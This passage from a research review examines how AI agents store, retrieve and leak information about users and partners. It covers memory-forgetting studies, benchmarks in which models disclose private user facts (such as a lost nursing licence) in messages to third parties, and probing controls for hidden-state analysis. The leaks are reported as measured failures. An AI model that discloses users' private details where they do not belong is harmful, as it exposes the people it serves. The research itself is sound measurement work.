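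The number of notes an agent keeps is a poor measure of how much it knows about a partner. In a small pilot with two simulated users, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) started from three facts about each user. After eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had each written down more than 120 inferred attributes. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to retain earlier attributes. If the conversations revealed nothing beyond the three facts, the additional attributes are guesses, and all the notes together contain no more information about the user than those facts did.

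Agents also rarely delete or revise their memories. In the simulated story worlds of *Agentsensus* (2026), agents constantly stored and recalled memories but never chose to forget or revise one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and similarly found more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to discarding it.

### Facts for requests nobody has made yet

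The user's job search is surplus when the assistant books a table, but next week the user may want help with a CV. This is the best argument for keeping everything, and Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, provide some evidence for it. Their system, RD-Forget, keeps a full archive and builds a new selection from it for each question:

1. A language model reads the archive together with the question. It extracts the relevant facts and marks any that later facts have replaced.
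2. For a question about the present, the system leaves out the replaced facts. For a question about the past, it can bring them back.
3. The model ranks what remains, and the system fills a budget of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text).

In their example, Mira has left Acme for Beryl, which is in Lyon. The system needs Beryl and Lyon to answer where Mira works now, and Acme to answer where Mira worked before.

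Li and Li tested how much it helps to know the question in advance by leaving the question out of the first step, so the model had to build one general-purpose memory. In a separate test, they left facts in use even after those facts had been replaced.

| Test | Questions | Full system | Question hidden | Points lost | Replaced facts left in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | 86 | 91.9% | 77.9% | 14.0 | 68.6% |
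| Updated facts | 78 | 93.6% | 82.1% | 11.5 | 60.3% |
| Chains of changing facts | 100 | 74.0% | 56.0% | 18.0 | 51.0% |

All these results come from one model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Two runs of the full system differed by up to 3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the losses. The ranking step still had access to the question, which suggests that the general memory lacked information needed for the answers. Leaving outdated facts in use lowered scores even more, so a full archive helps only if the agent keeps most of it out of use.

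But this doesn't show that a full archive contains no surplus. The test questions are about the stored material, whereas a real user may never return to most of what they mention. And if every conceivable question counts as part of the task, any fact could be needed, so no agent ever has a surplus.

A better version estimates the expected loss from forgetting a fact. If the fact will matter later with probability $p$, and lacking it would then cause a loss $v$, the expected loss is $pv$. Often the agent could ask again. If asking causes a loss $c$, the expected loss becomes $p \min(v, c)$. For example, if the job search has a 20% chance of mattering and not knowing about it would cause a loss of 1, the expected loss from forgetting it is 0.2. If the assistant can ask at a loss of 0.05, the expected loss is only 0.01, and a reference policy with a tolerance of 0.02 doesn't need the note. Asking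 helps only if the agent notices that something is missing, and an assistant that has forgotten a severe allergy may not realise that it should ask.

An agent that leaves a fact out of today's context can still retrieve it from its archive next week, so possible requests in later interactions don't justify retrieving it now. A researcher can therefore count a retrieved fact as surplus if the agent doesn't need it for the current request or later in the same interaction.

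In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) used a system called TraceRetain to test how much it matters what an agent discards. An agent based on GPT-5-mini did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and could look up five of its earlier attempts each time. Some versions kept every attempt and others kept only 50. In one condition, Reddy added three failed attempts as distractors after each real memory.

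| Memory | Successes out of 100, ordinary | Successes out of 100, distractors | Relevant share of retrieved memories, ordinary | Relevant share, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 88 | – | – |
| Everything | 97.5 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Latest 50 | 96 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| 50 with the best scores (tuned) | 96 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

Memory clearly helped on the ordinary tasks, but the rule for discarding memories made no clear difference. With distractors, the rules differed sharply in how relevant the retrieved memories were, but the margins of error for task success still overlapped. The distractors also favoured the tuned score, which penalises failed attempts. The ordinary tasks also show that retrieving unneeded memories may matter little to the output. The agent with unlimited storage completed nearly all of them, even though about four in five of the memories it retrieved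 failed the relevance test, which may be too strict.

The memories in Reddy's work describe tasks, which limits what we can conclude from them about partners. Many household tasks are similar, so an agent that loses one record of heating an egg probably has another. But a user may mention their passport country only once. Reddy's results support discarding repetitive experience, while the losses in Li and Li's tests show the risk of discarding facts recorded only once.

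### Stored facts in the wrong message

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measures the output stage. It pairs each of ten generated user profiles, which average 147 facts, with about 46 writing tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. Only facts on which all three personas agreed were scored, an average of 7 to share and 84 to withhold per task.

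The models received the whole profile in their prompt, so no retrieval step filtered the facts and only the model could leave any out. Each model attempted every task five times, and a second model checked which facts each message stated outright. A fact counts as a *violation* if it ever appeared in a message where it didn't belong. *Completeness* is the average share of necessary facts that a message included.

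| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one message to a landlord, a model mentioned that the user had temporarily lost their nursing licence. More often, models chose the right topic but gave too much detail. Writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter prompts reduced violations but made the messages less complete.

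The violation score counts a fact as leaked if it appears at least once across all tasks and attempts, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of messages leak something. GPT-5 scored 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt each, and 25.1% after 40 tasks with five attempts each. A fact with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any given message has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 200 messages. This is a sensible way to count for a user who can't take back a disclosure, but it is a poor measure of the average surplus in a message.

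These models are from 2025 or earlier. Training seems to help where prompts didn't. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to keep violations below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out two flaws in the benchmark: many of its facts make sense only alongside others, and much of the released data lacks labels.

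Pulipaka and colleagues study replies to the user instead of messages to third parties. In each of 200 test cases, a model answers a question while its context contains about ten stored facts, including some from unrelated parts of the user's life. The model fails a case if an irrelevant fact distorts any of three replies. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 reasoning model. The researchers searched for cases that models fail, so ordinary users should see fewer failures.

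They also tried filtering the facts before the model saw them. Admitting only facts whose wording closely resembled the question cut the average rate of irrelevant intrusions from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which the model failed to use a fact it needed rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the facts instead, irrelevant intrusions fell only from 50% to 31%, and missed facts rose only from 19% to 27%.

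Claude Opus 4.5 included irrelevant facts in 18% of cases and failed to use needed ones in only 2%. GPT-4o included irrelevant facts in 13% of cases but failed to use needed ones in 53%, so its low output surplus may partly reflect how little it used its memory.

### Standards other than reward

Privacy norms distinguish necessary from excessive information differently than a reference policy does. *Data minimisation*, a principle in the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Another principle, *storage limitation*, restricts how long an organisation may keep the data. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply both to assistants' memories. Possible future use is a weak justification for keeping data under either principle, so both conflict with the case for a full archive.

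*Contextual integrity*, a theory Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, concerns where information goes. Mireshghallah and colleagues use it to define a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks social norms. For example, a user's blood pressure belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their landlord.

Information can be necessary for reward and still violate these norms. An assistant that plans shifts for an employer might do better if it knew which employees were trying to have children. If the reward depends only on filling shifts, an exactly optimal reference policy requires that information, but most people would object to the assistant using it.

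A researcher can measure the excess over a norm with the same formula by replacing $C_q(Z)$ with the facts that the norm permits. The result belongs alongside the task surplus. Deciding what the norm permits is difficult. In *CIMemories*, about 56 of the 147 facts per task had no agreed label, even though the same model served as all three judges.

Designers can build norms into any stage, including storage and retrieval. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell an agent to load its long-term notes only in direct chats with its user, never in group chats. Under that rule, the agent still stores surplus knowledge but doesn't retrieve it where strangers could see it. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) applies privacy to storage by using how sensitive each memory is to help decide what the agent forgets. Over 300 simulation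 runs, a hybrid of several forgetting rules scored best on a measure that combines privacy with coherence, goal completion, social recall and cost. The ranking might change if privacy counted for most of the score.

### Notes about other agents

Some designs require agents to keep notes on one another. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated society, each agent keeps a record on every other agent that lists alliances, conflicts, level of trust and recent interactions. Agents keep these records whether or not their current task involves the other agent.

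Few researchers have examined what agents write about each other. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) analyses the notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma agents kept over nearly 59,000 steps of multi-agent tasks. It uses simple text detectors to find features such as turn numbers and status fields. Adding detectors for partner traits would be an easy way to estimate how much information about partners the notes contain.

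*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* tests whether records about other agents are useful, although the records are statistics rather than text. Six agents each receive one passage, and only two of the passages contain evidence for the answer. Each agent repeatedly uses a record of how useful each peer has been to choose whose answer to read, then revises its own. After 40 questions, the agents answer 40 new ones with either their saved records or empty ones.

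Agents with saved records consulted other evidence holders more often than agents with empty records, by 4.9 percentage points for those based on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for those based on Gemma-4-31B. Their final answers did not detectably improve. The score changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and by +0.2 points for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). Information about peers can therefore affect an agent's behaviour without being necessary for the task. If the reference policy is allowed to lose two points, the saved records count as surplus. This applies only to the information carried over, because agents with empty records also learned about their peers while working through the new questions.

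## Other explanations for apparent surplus

A researcher can find surplus information about a partner in an agent that has no tendency to model its partners, even after choosing a sensible reference policy, allowing for correlated traits and setting a floor from the input text. Networks carry information that training never taught them to keep, and a probe can itself compute information that the researcher then attributes to the agent.

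### Traces in untrained networks

A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the latest observation, so every observation leaves a trace even if the weights are random. In the simplest case, a single unit multiplies its old value by a constant $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and adds the new observation:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + o_t$$

An observation from $k$ steps ago still contributes $\lambda^k$ of its original size. With $\lambda = 0.99$, that is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500.

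Suppose the observation is 1 when the partner moves and 0 when it doesn't. The unit settles at about 50 if the partner moves on every second step, and at about 10 if it moves on every tenth. A linear probe could read the partner's speed from this unit perfectly, although nobody trained the unit to track anything.

*Reservoir computing* deliberately uses such traces. Researchers leave a random recurrent network (the reservoir) unchanged and train only an output layer that reads its state. The best-known reservoirs have the *echo state property*, meaning the influence of the starting state fades until the state depends only on the inputs. The influence of each input also fades, but often slowly enough to be useful.

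In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent units of game-playing agents at their random starting values and trained only the other layers. In one task, the agent sees a single bit, then only zeros, and must report the bit at the end. Agents with a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, always succeeded with delays of up to 128 steps, whether the GRU was frozen or trained. With another type, the LRU, the limit was 256 steps for the frozen version and 512 for the trained one. Across 18 other settings that test memory, agents averaged 0.464 with a frozen LRU and 0.458 with a trained one. Agents with a frozen GRU achieved 89% of the score of those with a trained one.

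The agents in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* also use a GRU. A partner's speed should be easier to carry forward than a single bit, because the partner reveals it again with every move. Passive traces could therefore account for some of that study's probe accuracy, and its random-number baseline can't rule this out.

Language research has found similar results. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) compared trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, with random ones. On average across ten tasks, the best random encoders came within 1.7 points of InferSent, a trained encoder. They scored 0.4 points higher than SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. However, SkipThought used older word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent individual words).

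The control is an untrained network with the same architecture as the agent's. The researcher should run it on the trained agent's recorded episodes, so that both networks receive the same observations, and train the same kind of probe on each. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, call reporting results from untrained networks crucial. They tried to decode speech sounds from the states of three networks. For one network, a classifier that used the state at a single moment scored only slightly better on the trained version than on the untrained one. Pooling the states over a whole utterance separated the two versions more clearly, but pooling doesn't suit a measurement of memory, for the same reason that the averaged states in the Overcooked study don't.

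The comparison needs more than one untrained network. In *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026), a measure of how much of the past could be recovered from the state ranged from 17.4 to 20.7 across 12 random reservoirs that differed only in their seed. The untrained networks' starting weights also need to come from the same distribution as the agent's, because in *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022), the memory of a random network depended heavily on its dynamical regime.

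The researcher can also use the untrained network's state as the baseline in Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing. This works only with simple probes, because a powerful probe may recover the whole history from the untrained state and find nothing new in the trained state.

If the trained network scores higher than the untrained one, training made the trait easier to read, but perhaps only by improving the agent's memory in general. An agent that has learned to remember which pot it filled may also remember everything else better. If the two networks score the same, the trained agent may still have learned to use a trace that was there from the start.

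### No pressure to forget

Training adjusts a network's weights to increase its reward, so it creates no pressure to remove a stored fact that doesn't affect reward, unless the fact takes up space that something useful needs. Networks usually have plenty of space. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents*, the partners used in training had one of six speeds at each of two subtasks. This gives 36 combinations, or 5.2 bits if they are equally common. The agent's hidden state had 128 units, which could hold 128 bits even if each unit had only two possible values.

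In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that networks can represent properties their training never required. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so they had no reason to distinguish tenses, while others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both kinds of network for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. For one typical network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time with past-tense training and 82.9% with ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. This result closely resembles the one for Overcooked agents that trained with a single partner, whose states still revealed the speeds of other partners.

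In a second experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. When they cut the network from 600 hidden units to as few as 10, it did the main task equally well, but the probe became less accurate. Spare capacity therefore explains at least part of the surplus in this case.

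However, networks sometimes discard useless information even though they aren't penalised for keeping it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on tasks such as mazes in which part of the state was hidden. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the beliefs of an ideal observer. The hidden state came to carry more information about variables that mattered for control and less about irrelevant ones. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house while sensing only their own movement. The agents remembered about 1,000 steps of experience, but their memories left out detours that hadn't helped them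 reach the goal.

Measuring surplus at several stages of training is therefore worthwhile. If surplus starts at the level of an untrained network and falls, the agent is probably still losing passive traces. If it rises well above that level, passive traces can't be the whole explanation.

To test for spare capacity, a researcher can retrain the agent with a smaller memory or penalise it for holding partner information. If the surplus disappears and the reward doesn't change, the agent had kept the information because it had spare capacity. Penalties don't always remove the information, though. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks against an adversary, a second network that tried to read a property irrelevant to the task, but this training didn't completely suppress the property.

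Neither change shows whether the agent treats partners differently from anything else it sees. To test that, the researcher needs an equally irrelevant fact about something other than the partner. Suppose the partner mentions the random code for its locker, and an equally long random code is printed on a crate. If the agent later recalls both codes 60% of the time, its memory keeps most things, and we have no evidence of a special interest in partners. If it recalls the locker code 60% of the time and the crate code 20%, a generally good memory can't explain the difference. But the agent may notice speech more readily than labels on crates, so the partner should mention both codes in similar sentences.

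### Probes that learn the labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so a flexible one may simply memorise the speed of each partner it recognises.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the internal states of the language model ELMo. For their *control task*, they gave each word type a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

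| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the 1,000-unit probe does almost as well on meaningless labels. Its high accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents them.

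To check whether a probe is just recognising partners, the researcher can assign each partner a random label, A or B, and keep it for all of that partner's episodes. This control would suit the Overcooked study, where every test partner also appeared in the probes' training data. If a probe predicts speed with 90% accuracy but the random labels with only 55%, it isn't just recognising partners. If it predicts both with 90% accuracy, it may be doing only that. The control is uninformative when all the test partners are new, because their random labels can't be predicted.

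The random labels should follow whatever structure a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, where states from earlier positions succeed more often. One of its controls gives every state at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. If fast partners appeared mostly in one kitchen, a researcher could likewise give each kitchen a single random label or shuffle the real labels within each kitchen.

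Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the probe has to work instead. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to somebody who has the network's states but not the labels. In the version that is easier to apply, the sender transmits the labels in $S$ blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ examples in the first block, the total is

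$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{states})$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, half with fast partners and half with slow ones, and the first block contains 100. If the probe is right 90% of the time after that block and assigns 90% probability to each prediction, the total is $100 + 900 \times 0.47 \approx 522$ bits. If it does no better than guessing for the first 800 episodes and only then reaches 90%, the total is $800 + 200 \times 0.47 \approx 894$ bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but the second has to learn the labels almost one by one instead of finding a simple pattern as the first does.

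Description length can reveal differences that accuracy hides or even reverses. Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's word embeddings was more accurate with random labels (96.3%) than with real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo's first contextual layer with a version that had random weights above the trained word embeddings. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

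*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe reached 74% on them. Under that assumption, this would make it the least selective probe in the study, contrary to the paper's other evidence.

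This second objection matters especially for partners. A probe can learn random partner labels only if the agent's memory distinguishes the partners. If the probe succeeds even among partners of the same class, the memory holds details that the task doesn't require. Low selectivity then undermines the claim that the agent represents speed but supports the claim that it holds surplus information.

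Probe learning also doesn't explain the results of Ravichander and colleagues. If a word was associated with a property in the probe's training data, they left that word out of the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. More flexible probes weren't consistently more accurate either.

### General knowledge from pretraining

A language model learns patterns about people from its training text, and can use them to infer traits that a partner never mentioned. Suppose half of an assistant's users have a toddler. Of the users with a toddler, 80% prefer morning appointments, while 80% of the others prefer afternoons. An assistant that remembers only whether the user has a toddler can guess the preferred time correctly 80% of the time, which gives it 0.28 bits of information about the preference. A probe might find this guess in the assistant's internal state, and a researcher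 might mistakenly conclude that the assistant had stored the user's preference.

Inherited knowledge can make up much of what a probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues' networks started with word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the researchers replaced these with random embeddings and repeated the main training, a probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in one design, so most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained embeddings rather than the task. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders also used pretrained word embeddings, so their high scores reflect inherited knowledge as well as passive traces. The stereotyped guesses about users that Neplenbroek and colleagues found in language-model agents probably have a similar origin.

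A researcher can test for such guesses by removing the usual correlation. In a simulated population where parents of toddlers are as likely as anyone else to prefer afternoons, the assistant's guess is right only half the time and carries 0 bits. An assistant that has recorded what each user said about appointments would still do well. Planted facts are a more thorough version of this test, because an assistant can't infer a randomly drawn locker code from general knowledge.

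Swapping partners' notes can show how much of the agent's knowledge is specific to one partner. Wang, Unal and colleagues compared the right user's notes with another user's, but the other user should also come from the same group. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts the preferred time for 90% of users with their own notes, 80% with notes from another user who matches them on whether they have a toddler, and 50% with no notes. Of the 40 points that notes add, 30 come from what the group has in common and only 10 are specific to the user.

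These tests cover only the groups and correlations that the researcher thought of. For example, if parents of toddlers also tend to write shorter messages, the assistant could use message length instead. A model may also treat unusual combinations of traits as a sign that the user isn't real. And it may have learned about particular people during pretraining, so these tests should use invented partners.

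### Retained but unused

Researchers have to change an agent's memory and watch its behaviour to find out whether the agent uses what it holds about its partner. Wijmans and colleagues let one agent travel between two points in a house, then copied its memory into a second agent. The second agent made the same trip far better than it did without that memory, and often took shortcuts, so the memory contained something it could use.

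*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents* proposes a similar experiment for future work, in which an agent would start with its final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner. The control should start with the final hidden state from an episode with a different partner in the same kitchen, since remembering the kitchen could also help.

The effects of removing information are harder to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a network performs equally well after an edit suppresses a property, it didn't need that property. But if performance falls, the edit may have damaged something else. In the population where side and colour are 90% correlated, an agent that stores only the side also holds 0.53 bits about colour. An edit that removes all information about colour from its memory must also remove the side, so the agent plays worse even though it never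 used colour.

Replacing a partner's colour in the agent's memory with another partner's, while leaving the side unchanged, does less damage than deleting the colour. The researcher should also make a random change of the same size elsewhere in the memory to see how much any disturbance affects the agent. If behaviour doesn't change after the edit, the agent may still have a second copy of the original colour, so the researcher should use a probe to check that it is gone.

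| Explanation | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Passive traces of the input | several untrained networks of the same architecture, run on the same episodes | training may have improved memory in general |
| No pressure to forget | smaller memories, penalties, and an equally irrelevant fact that isn't about the partner | the agent may notice one fact more readily than the other |
| A probe that learns the labels | random labels and description length | success on random labels may itself reveal a surplus |
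| General knowledge from pretraining | swapped notes and populations without the usual correlations | the researcher may have missed a correlation |
| Retained but unused | transplanting, replacing or removing the information | the edit may damage other information or miss a copy |
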